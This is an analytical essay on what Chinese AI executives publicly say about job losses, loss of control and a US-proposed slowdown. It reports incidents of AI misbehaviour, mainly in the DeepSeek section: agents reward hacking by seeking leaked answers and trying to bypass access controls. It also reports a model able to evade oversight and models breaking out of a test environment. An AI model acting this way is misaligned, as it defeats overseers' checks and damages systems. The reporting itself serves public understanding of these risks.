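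Courts and arbitrators have treated job losses from AI as a matter of employers' duties. On 28 April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published its decision in the case of a worker surnamed Zhou, who checked the accuracy of text from AI models. *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, by Chen and Qin of Caixin, reports that Zhou's employer cited advances in AI and offered him a different post, which would have cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. Zhou refused and the company dismissed him. He won at arbitration. The company then sued and lost in the Yuhang District Court, and the intermediate court upheld that verdict.

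Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to carry out. The Hangzhou court reasoned that adopting AI doesn't automatically count as such a change, because a company chooses to do it to stay competitive. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the employer was not downsizing or in financial difficulty. The alternative post was also not a reasonable offer, because it came with a 40 percent pay cut.

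Beijing's labour bureau had publicised a similar case in December 2025. An arbitration panel there found for a map-data worker surnamed Liu, and the bureau said the employer had shifted the risks of its technological change onto him. Liu's compensation was 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*.

These decisions limit one legal ground for dismissal but don't forbid automation. Stephen G. points out that companies can still reduce staff through attrition and short-term contracts. Many seem to do so quietly. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes companies caught between pressure to adopt AI quickly and official fear of visible job losses. According to The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights*, the government has warned employers not to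 cut jobs openly. An executive who announced that AI had replaced a thousand of the company's own staff would therefore be taking a greater risk than Chen did with a forecast about humanity.

### The campaign against pessimism

Chen gave his forecast during a censorship campaign against pessimism. On 22 September 2025 the CAC announced a two-month drive against "malicious incitement of conflict" and "negative outlooks on life such as world-weariness" (Dawn, *China says combating 'malicious' content in 2-month social media crackdown*, 2025). The drive had about two weeks left when Chen called himself a pessimist about society. If the CAC had wanted to silence every gloomy prediction about AI, a speech at a national conference would have been an obvious target.

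The campaign did touch on work. Youth unemployment had reached 18.9 percent that August, a record under the current method of counting. Shijie Wang argues in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (2025) that the CAC redefined online frustration over youth unemployment as "negative energy" that threatens national security. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes a widely shared list of targets that includes mockery of "bizarre bosses". Neither account mentions layoffs caused by AI.

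China may have imposed further restrictions in 2026. *China Tightens Media Censorship as Economic Woes Deepen* (Tseng, 2026) reports claims by Chinese media workers that internal directives label graduate unemployment "sensitive content". The article comes from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party, and it concerns the weak economy more than AI.

The Chinese press has continued to cover AI layoffs. *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, a Caixin article republished by Global Neighbours, describes a company that dismissed its whole Beijing operations team after switching to AI-generated dramas. The state-run Workers' Daily published a series on protecting labour rights in the "AI wave", according to Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*. So there is no good evidence that the 2025 campaign or a later one banned the subject.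 Censors could still use the broad wording about pessimism against an angry post by someone who lost a job to AI, and outsiders might never hear of it.

State media do try to manage public anxiety about AI. Sheehan cites an early 2026 article in Science and Technology Daily whose headline said that "technological anxiety" must be controllable too. Science and Technology Daily told technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and platforms to stop playing up the idea that people who don't use it will be left behind. A company selling AI tools might well go against that advice if it repeated a forecast like Chen's every week.

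### Other executives on jobs

Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, had been more practical than Chen. According to Stephen G., Liu used the Two Sessions in March 2025 to propose special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI and a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs. He also wanted companies that use AI heavily to report how many jobs it replaces, to help the authorities predict unemployment. Unlike Chen, Liu asked the state to act, but he did so as a deputy, in a setting meant for such requests, and he presented job losses as a problem that better administration could handle.

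In 2026 the emphasis was on adapting, as with the AI courses that Liu proposed in March. In February Kai-Fu Lee, chief executive of the AI company 01.AI, appeared on the state broadcaster's video platform to discuss AI agents in business. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026), an account of the programme, highlights the AI literacy that young people should acquire. This focus is close to the official line, since *People's Daily* was also recommending lifelong learning as a safety net. It puts more of the burden on workers than Chen did, and gives less attention to what happens if there are too few jobs for them to retrain for.

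Companies have apparently been more open in private. AI Toggler's *China's AI Push* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Vice Premier He Lifeng asked large employers how AI might affect their workforces. Some replied that full adoption could eliminate 30 percent or more of their jobs. Chen's "whistleblowers" would have to publish such estimates, but no large Chinese employer is known to have published any for its own staff.

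### Where a labour warning becomes political

An executive who blamed the job losses on the state's plans would be criticising economic policy. The AI Plus plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chen said companies' pursuit of profit made the replacement of workers unstoppable, but he did not mention that the government was also encouraging them to adopt AI. Index on Censorship says the line between moaning and blaming the authorities is fine, because a government that claims to run everything gets blamed when things go wrong.

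Two academic economists, neither of whom runs a company that depends on official approval, have gone further. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Cai Fang's view that technological progress has no "trickle down effect on employment" and cites Nie Huihua's argument that AI benefits business owners and not workers.

Calls for redistribution are delicate too. Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he says breeds idleness. Limited measures are still acceptable, such as Liu's insurance and the special taxes of 0.5 to 3 percent that a senior official of the state-run trade union federation suggested to fund unemployment benefits. But if AI replaced most jobs, as Chen predicted, temporary benefits would not be enough. Chen did not explain how most people would live without wages.

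A call for workers to organise would be riskier still. In 2024, after Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, a taxi company there caused an uproar online by publishing a letter that accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Several people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan that the episode had made officials take job losses seriously. He also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides, but he could find no record of such a protest. The state's suppression of labour activists, which Yaqiu Wang describes, is evidence of a limit on workers and campaigners. It is little evidence of a limit on executives, who as employers would have no reason to call for a strike even if the authorities allowed it.

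## Loss of human control: DeepSeek, Tencent and Tang Jie of Zhipu

Chinese companies are free to raise the danger of an AI system escaping human control, and three did so in 2026. DeepSeek published a paper about AI agents that tried to cheat during training. Tencent released outside tests of a new model's most serious risks. Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation. None of these statements is known to have been deleted, and none of the companies is known to have been penalised. But DeepSeek and Tencent wrote mainly for specialists, while Chen Deli gave his forecast about jobs from a conference stage, so their candour is weaker evidence of what executives can say in public.

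### DeepSeek's paper about its own agents

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026, in English. It describes the computing platform on which the company trains and tests AI agents. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, is the last of about 130 authors. During training, an agent attempts a task such as repairing a program, software scores the result, and the company adjusts the model to make high scores more likely. Each attempt runs in a "sandbox", an environment that is supposed to isolate the agent from everything else. One unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes a day.

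The paper's introduction lists seven features of this work that shaped the design. The sixth is "Agent execution is untrustworthy," meaning that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with parts of the system. The concern is damage to DeepSeek's own servers and to other training runs on the same machines.

Newspaper readers met the word "untrusted" in a more alarming context. Thorbecke's (2026) column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cited the paper as a blunt warning and also discussed AI killing everyone. Engineers use the word more routinely for code they have to assume could do harm, and Huang and colleagues use it elsewhere for any code a model writes. In October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, announced the topic with a headline about how DeepSeek "mitigates agentic reward hacking". Reward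 hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

The later pages justify some of the alarm, though. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched for leaked answers instead of solving problems. After engineers added access controls to stop this, an agent's attempt to bypass them forced a file system to shut down. Other agents caused crashes through ordinary mistakes. The researchers write that "no single mechanism can prevent all agent misbehavior and system failures" and that their own controls address only part of the problem.

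Lei Jun blamed criminals who misuse AI, whereas DeepSeek's engineers disclose trouble that their own models caused with no criminal involved. But they were writing for people who build similar platforms, the only harm they describe is to DeepSeek's equipment, and their remedy is better engineering. They ask nothing of the government and don't suggest that the public should be afraid.

They also let agents build the practice environments in which other agents train, because building them by hand would take too long, and they present this as a way to save labour. According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many Westerners underestimate how far along China is in self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. DeepSeek's agent-built environments may be an example. If so, counting how often Chinese companies use the phrase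 "recursive self-improvement" would understate how much they disclose about it.

### Tencent's system card

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column of 1 December, that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of "frontier risks". These are the gravest dangers of the most capable models, and usually include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control. Thorbecke doesn't say which of these risks the evaluators tested or what they found. The card is therefore better evidence that Tencent accepts outside scrutiny than that it fears losing control of Hy4.

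Publishing a card is also safer than giving a speech, because no individual executive has to say publicly that the product is dangerous. American laboratories made the format familiar, so a worrying test result in a card looks like diligence. The likely readers are developers choosing a model, business customers and foreign officials who want reassurance.

Tencent sounded different when it was promoting the model. In its announcement of the Hy4 preview, Tencent wrote that the model had proposed ways to improve its own training, run the experiments and used the results in the next round. The company listed this "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop" as an achievement, alongside a 31.8 percent gain in the speed of the system that runs the model. TC260's framework had treated the same process as a reason for vigilance. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement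 "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

### How rare published safety reports are

Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke uses the figure to show how little Chinese companies used to publish, but doesn't name the analysts, explain how they counted or say that all 857 models are Chinese. They could be, since Bloomberg Intelligence puts the number of large language models in China at nearly 1,000.

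The percentage depends heavily on how the analysts counted. Treating every small variant of a model as a separate release would lower it, because developers often write one report for a whole family. Counting a page on safety inside a technical paper as a report would raise it. The figure is good enough to show that such reports were rare among whatever models the analysts examined, but not whether Chinese companies publish fewer than American ones.

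Several Chinese companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship model closed. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group, without funding from DeepSeek, found another DeepSeek model safer than its predecessors but still able to evade oversight. Each of these companies acted as if its models could be dangerous, though Moonshot was presumably concerned about human attackers.

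### Tang Jie on models that improve themselves

Tang Jie has said more about loss of control under his own name than Liang or any Tencent executive. On 17 September 2026 he posted an account of how an AI agent driven by GLM-5.3, one of Zhipu's models, had improved the software that runs those models. The agent did most of the work in two weeks and roughly tripled the amount the system could process, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*.

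Tang said such agents get stuck because, although they can usually write the code, they often can't tell why a change has made things worse. From a message that output has fallen by 20 percent, an agent can learn that something is broken, but not where. Zhipu's engineers therefore built a set of quick, lightweight checks that the agent could use to find out whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. Every task an agent completes this way can then serve as practice for its successor, so the improvements might accumulate.

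"We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote, as quoted in Chinese in ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). He added that people still set the goals, build the environment that provides feedback and review every high-risk change. In ifeng's account, Tang wrote nothing else about safety, and the rest of his post describes engineering progress. A week earlier, Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60 percent of it for recursive self-improvement. The company plans to train its next model in environments built by the previous one, using data that models generate and check while people inspect samples.

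By November Tang was giving more attention to the danger. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang saw self-improvement as a critical route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Tang also argued that it would create new risks for human oversight. Thorbecke then quoted him as saying that self-improvement requires international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world". Thorbecke says only that Tang made the remark "recently" and doesn't name the occasion, so his audience is unclear.

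The remark places little burden on Zhipu, because governments would have to do the cooperating and it doesn't oblige the company to train its next model more slowly. It also fits Tang's argument from July that security comes from openness, which Popa (2026) describes in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. Still, Tang was admitting that no country, including China, can make this technology safe by itself.

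Zhipu was more specific in a document that it wrote with Concordia AI and published in English in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts a set of "red lines", which are outcomes a developer must treat as unacceptable, and "yellow lines", which are early signs of trouble. Loss of control has its own red lines, as do cyberattack, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. But the framework leaves loss of control out of its list of the risks of open-weight models, because Zhipu and Concordia AI know of "no substantial evidence" that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

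This position is coherent, since the document is about the extra risk that comes from openness. It is also convenient for a company that gives its weights away, and other points in the document count against it. Tse and colleagues write that nobody can take back a model once it has been released, that harmless fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards, and that a flaw such as the ability to game monitoring can spread to every product built on it. All of this would seem to make an uncontrolled model harder to stop. In the same document, Zhipu has put its name to a statement that loss of control is unacceptable and avoided saying that its own way of releasing models could contribute to it.

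### Who spoke first, Tang or the party

Official calls for international cooperation on AI are much older than Tang's. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which about thirty countries agreed that many AI risks "are best addressed through international cooperation". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a US research institute that favours strict limits on AI, includes the declaration in a collection of such statements. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a professor who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, made nearly the same point as Tang in an interview with People's Daily (2026). Zeng said that creating the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might not need international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity would.

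Two days before Xi's speech of 17 July on human control, the party's journal of theory, *Qiushi*, published Wen Ping's commentary *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool", 2026). Xi combined control with speed, comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) on the journal's website. An executive can therefore quote Xi in favour of control without implying that anyone should slow down.

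The website went further the following week. That month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, used the incident to explain why a machine with no ill will could still be dangerous. Zhong retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole Earth to do it, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control completely. Zhong also presented sceptics' views, but reported that more and more people regard the risk as real. The article blamed lax American regulation for the accident and insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

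A party website had thus published the classic argument for an AI catastrophe eight weeks before Tang's post. TC260's framework, which included a cautious passage on self-improvement, came out three days before the post. Tang's remarks on control and cooperation therefore came after similar official statements, but Zhipu had announced self-improvement as a goal in the week before the framework appeared. The timing doesn't show that Tang copied anybody. He works on these systems and could have reached the same view independently.

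Tang spoke before the strongest official warning. On 16 November, two weeks after Li's report, *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), a runaway rise in AI's abilities. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that AI could then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Tang's line about "all the world" is undated and could have come before or after the article. On 19 November Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and China's summary repeated that AI should be "always under human control".

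Although some readers took the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view, it doesn't prove that the leadership now expects a catastrophe, and it did not call for slowing down. On the same day, *Qiushi* published *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵*, in which Zhou Guoping (2026) argues that AI is a machine made by people and not a new species. Zhou saw no clear sign that AI would become conscious, doubted that it could produce a revolutionary idea, and was fairly relaxed about it taking over most work. Party outlets therefore publish opposing views on how likely people are to lose control of AI, a question that Xi has left open.

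More basically, the party can tolerate the theme because, as Thorbecke points out, Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens its grip on power. Executives who warn about losing control of AI are usually asking for more control, which the party is glad to provide, and they can do so without criticizing any official.

### What executives leave out

Executives and their companies have said that agents misbehave, that people must review risky changes and that countries should cooperate. No serving executive of a Chinese AI company is known to have said in public that the company's next model could kill people, or that the company should stop developing it. Some American developers are less guarded. Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Thorbecke. Zhipu, which was raising money in the same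 season, told investors that it would spend most of the money on self-improvement.

A few statements come close. Chen Deli called for technology companies to become "guardians of humanity", though he didn't propose that DeepSeek stop. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Liang Wenfeng and Tang have both discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Alibaba's decision to keep its stronger model closed could be a sign of alarm, or simply a way to charge for it. Jamestown Foundation (2025) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as calling AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal".

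Chinese academics publicly raise risks that the executives don't. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng Yi said there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and cause human extinction. The news site Guancha used the remark as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In April, Zeng and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, had joined American scholars on Capitol Hill to warn publicly about existential risk, according to the institute Xue leads (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). Zeng even told People's Daily that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to lead humanity into an irreversible disaster.

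The party's main newspaper printed that sentence, so there can't be a general ban on mentioning extinction or a slower pace. Executives must have other reasons for avoiding them. One is that a founder who called the next model a threat to human life would frighten customers and shareholders in any country. Another may be that they don't believe it is such a threat. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a path to AGI but don't picture a rapid explosion driven by software alone. Similarly, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's remark is an obvious exception.

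Politics could also matter, because Beijing treats foreign calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold China back. Some AI safety terms have become suspect for the same reason. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Tsinghua scholar, accepts that advanced models pose real dangers and quotes Xi on human control. But Dong also argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. A founder who used these terms to argue for a halt might seem to side with the governments that restrict the company's supply of chips.

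Loss of control is therefore best classed as a topic executives can raise under certain conditions, though the evidence for those conditions is weak. No known rule forbids executives from saying that a model could kill people, and none is known to have been punished for saying so. The conditions are inferred from what executives avoid saying, and they could be avoiding it for commercial reasons alone. A chief executive who wanted to go further could quote Zeng's words from *People's Daily*, but would then have to explain why the company was still training its next model.

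## The United States as threat and as rival: Eric Xu of Huawei and the slowdown dispute

Chinese executives can describe the United States as a danger without much risk, because their own government does so all the time. It complains of American hacking, American limits on chip sales and the secrecy of American AI companies. Agreeing with an American about the dangers of AI is riskier, particularly when the American wants everybody to slow down. In September 2026 a reporter asked Eric Xu about such a proposal. Xu is one of the senior executives who take turns as chairman of Huawei, the telecoms and chip company. He replied that American companies may notice risks that Chinese companies don't, and that Chinese companies should speed up.

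### Dangers that come from America

A Chinese cybersecurity company can publicly accuse an American agency by name. In September 2022 Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, and a state body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the networks of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The US government had put 360 on an export blacklist two years earlier. The accusation concerned ordinary hacking, but Chinese officials have since extended the complaint to AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that two American models marked a new stage in cyberattack, a claim that security executives could repeat before describing their own products.

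Export controls are Huawei's particular grievance. The company designs the Ascend chips, which Chinese developers use in place of the American company Nvidia's. On 17 September 2026, at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, Xu told a reporter that China's drive to make its own chips was unavoidable. China Economic Net's (中国经济网) *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), an edited transcript, records his reasons. He said that a country of 1.4 billion people, whose life and work all depend on chips, can't stay at the mercy of others who offer to sell it a chip one day and refuse the next. Chinese chips may be somewhat worse, he said, but having them would end the daily worry. Xu did not name the United States in that answer, but he clearly meant it.

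The controls have also helped Huawei. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) traces the company's outsize role in China's $50 billion market for AI chips directly to American restrictions on Nvidia since 2023. Xu said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure but that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably overtaken it. He described the policy as a national danger, and he may be right, but it had also removed much of his company's main competition.

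A reporter also asked what cooperation Xu hoped for between China and the United States. *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), from the chip news site Xinzhixun (芯智讯), has a longer version of the question, in which the reporter mentions that the two countries' leaders would meet the following week and that AI would be part of their talks. China Economic Net's transcript leaves the meeting out. In his answer, Xu talked about trade and didn't mention safety cooperation, such as testing models together or warning each other of accidents. He said every Chinese entrepreneur wants peaceful coexistence and a market in which governments don't interfere with competition.

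The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) reported this as a wish that both governments would stay out of the market. Xu's examples, though, were companies that can't buy or sell what they want, which suggests he meant Washington. Taken literally, the wish would also rule out some Chinese policies, such as the funding and cheaper rent that local governments offer AI companies. But he had also said, approvingly, that the Chinese government would certainly push for self-sufficiency in chips.

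### Amodei's call and Beijing's answer

The question about slowing down came from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published five days earlier by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. He argued that AI had been advancing very fast since about that summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. The harms he listed were loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He thought that without an agreement to slow down, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would take similar steps.

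Chinese companies had reason to dislike the rest of the essay. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Amodei warned a Chinese lead in AI would mean "grave danger" for America and everyone else. He wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. He estimated that these measures, if carried out well, would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. He added that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

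A Chinese executive who endorsed the proposal would therefore have endorsed a call for Washington to hold back their own company. The executive could have accepted the safety argument and rejected the part about chips, but a headline would have been too short to explain that distinction.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Guo also called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all".

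The question put to Guo suggests that "fearmongering" referred at least partly to stoking fear of China, rather than to every warning that AI might escape human control. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Guo was asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. The ministry also objected to "confrontation", which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A careful executive could have concluded that it was still acceptable to express worry about AI without making a case against China, though executives who were less careful or had more cautious communications departments would have concluded that the whole subject was unwelcome.

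The American government didn't support Amodei either. On 13 September Donald Trump played down calls to intervene, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Castillo and Chan wrote that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI at a meeting planned for 24 September. A Chinese chief executive who backed a slowdown in the days before that meeting would have contradicted both governments.

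### The argument about market dominance

Global Times had begun its attack before the ministry spoke, posting *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) just after midnight on 14 September. The article notes that Amodei mentioned China twelve times and quotes Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecoms commentator, who saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect Anthropic's advantage against growing competition from Chinese open-source models.

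The longer article of 18 September set out the commercial case. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power, including $35 billion worth from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had endorsed the slowdown in the same month that it released GPT-6 Astra. Global Times argued that these companies would behave differently if they believed what they said.

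That last step is weak because a company can want all developers to slow down together and still refuse to do it alone, knowing its rivals would pass it. Amodei was asking for coordination. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. The timing of the share sale is suggestive, but it fits more than one explanation. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that calling a technology dangerous makes its developer look like strategic infrastructure and raises its valuation. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, thought the slowdown could make disappointing revenue look like responsible leadership. These theories assume different reactions from investors, excitement at the warning in Liu's case and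 acceptance of lower growth in Zhang's.

Liu Dian of Fudan University made a better argument, which was that tests, audits and compliance rules cost money that an established company can spare more easily than a newcomer. Such rules could slow the competitors more than the leaders, whatever the leaders intended. Amodei said openly that he wanted America's lead to grow, so no one has to speculate about motives to argue that safety had become mixed up with national rivalry.

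The critics in these articles are analysts and academics, and not all of them dismissed the danger. Liu Shaoshan said people should take AI's long-term risks seriously. The newspaper proposed Chinese open-source software as the remedy, citing figures such as a 41 percent share of downloads on Hugging Face. That remedy is as convenient for Chinese companies as a slowdown might be for Anthropic. An executive who wanted to attack Amodei could have found all the arguments he needed in print by the morning after Xu spoke, and most of them several days earlier.

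### Xu's answer, sentence by sentence

A reporter asked Eric Xu what Huawei thought of the American companies' call to slow down, and he replied in about five sentences. Reuters quoted parts of his reply in English the same day. China Economic Net's Chinese transcript is fuller and differs from the Reuters quotations in some places that affect the meaning.

Xu began by saying that Chinese models are mostly open-source, so others can see how far they have come. The main American developers have more computing power, he said, and perhaps only they know what level their models have reached. This was a mild form of the official complaint about closed American models. It also explained why China was behind without criticising Chinese engineers, because his audience knew that American export controls had left Chinese companies short of chips. The point about openness was already a little out of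 date, because Alibaba kept the stronger version of its flagship model closed that autumn.

In Reuters' version, Xu then said that the Americans may perceive a type of risk that "people in China or AI model providers in China cannot". The Chinese transcript has him making a weaker claim, that people in China may not feel these risks strongly (感受并不强烈). Chinese developers could, on that wording, have noticed something without yet being very worried, whereas "cannot" implies that they are unable to perceive the risk, as if it existed only in models that China doesn't have.

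The next sentence attracted the headlines. Reuters quotes Xu as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to the level at which they could feel the risks too. In *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026), Stan summarises Xu's conclusion as a call to build faster until the danger becomes visible, which makes finding danger sound like the purpose. In the Chinese transcript, Xu says that China still has to quicken its own pace, and that when it can really feel this kind of risk, it may come to share the leading American developers' feeling. In this version, China speeds up for its own reasons and learns about the danger along the way, and there is no "may" in the part about speed.

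It is hard to say which version is closer to what he said. Reuters may have quoted an interpreter, and Huawei had time to edit its version. Xinzhixun's Chinese text follows the English more closely than China Economic Net's does, so it may be a translation back into Chinese.

Xu finished by saying that he had always believed in both developing AI and controlling its risks. Reuters reported this as "we need to strike a balance between driving AI development and managing AI risk". In Chinese, he added that AI should be turned towards good (向善) and not evil. Guo had said much the same about AI "for good" three days earlier, and Chinese officials have paired development with security for years. Xu's closing remarks do not commit Huawei to anything, but they make it harder to accuse him of not caring about risk, as his previous sentence might have led people to do.

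### What Xu conceded and what he left out

Xu conceded at Huawei's own annual conference that China is behind. The admission is less embarrassing for Huawei than it would be for some companies, because Huawei blames the gap on computing power, which it sells. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, put the point more bluntly in a headline, which said in effect that Chinese models were weaker and therefore needed to speed up. According to the same article, *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), which ifeng carried, Huawei itself published the session on 5 October. The company had nearly three weeks to remove the passage but left it in. The website of China Youth Daily reprinted China Economic Net's transcript two days after Huawei published the session.

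Xu's bigger concession is that the risks may be real. Global Times attributed the American warnings to money and power, while Xu treated them as reports from people who might have seen something he hadn't. He allowed that Chinese developers might one day feel the same way, a change of mind that the newspaper's argument would rule out. The Oxford researcher Zilan Qian, who unlike Xu doesn't work for a company that sells chips, told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster.

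But some Chinese developers had already seen more signs of danger than Xu's answer implies, though the Americans may well have seen worse. In the same month, DeepSeek's engineers described agents that cheated in training, and TC260 warned that AI was beginning to speed up its own development.

If a risk only becomes noticeable in a model strong enough to cause harm, a developer who waits to feel the danger will already have built that model. Developers can also learn from other developers' accidents. OpenAI promised that same week to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, so Chinese companies could have studied the evidence without reproducing the behaviour. Xu didn't say why they shouldn't, or why their own experience should count for more. He also named no test result, incident or level of ability at which China should slow down, so nobody could later hold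 him to the suggestion that it might.

Xu also did not repeat the charge of fearmongering or discuss Amodei's motives. He didn't say whether a race between the two countries made an accident more likely. He never described the risk, so a reader of the transcript can't tell whether he meant stolen passwords or the end of human control. He did not propose that China accept limits on its models if the United States relaxed its limits on chips. That deal would have suited Huawei's customers, though perhaps not Huawei, and proposing it would have meant negotiating in public on the government's behalf.

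The omission of any specific risk is more noticeable because Huawei expects autonomous systems to be widespread. That week the company forecast as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035, producing more than 90 percent of the world's AI processing traffic, and called agent security and privacy crucial technologies. Huawei can evidently discuss the danger at length when the remedy is a product.

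### Whether anyone endorsed a joint slowdown

No serving executive of a Chinese AI company is known to have endorsed Amodei's proposal, or any other plan for China and the United States to slow down together. According to Stan, the American congressman Ro Khanna invited Chinese laboratories to help control the pace of frontier AI development on the day that reports of Xu's remarks appeared. Tang Jie of Zhipu later called for international cooperation on self-improving AI, but he did not ask for a slowdown.

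This silence is weaker evidence than the silence about, say, the subjects forbidden by the content security standard. Xu is one executive answering one question, and most of the others may never have been asked it in public. A founder could have said something sympathetic in a long Chinese interview, and foreign reporters could have missed it. A few weeks is also a short time for companies to take a position on a competitor's proposal.

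Officials have already supplied language for saying that the race itself is dangerous. Guo condemned "vicious competition", and an executive could safely quote that phrase as long as listeners understood that the competitor was American. No serving executive is known to have said that China's own hurry adds to the danger, and Xu came close to saying the opposite.

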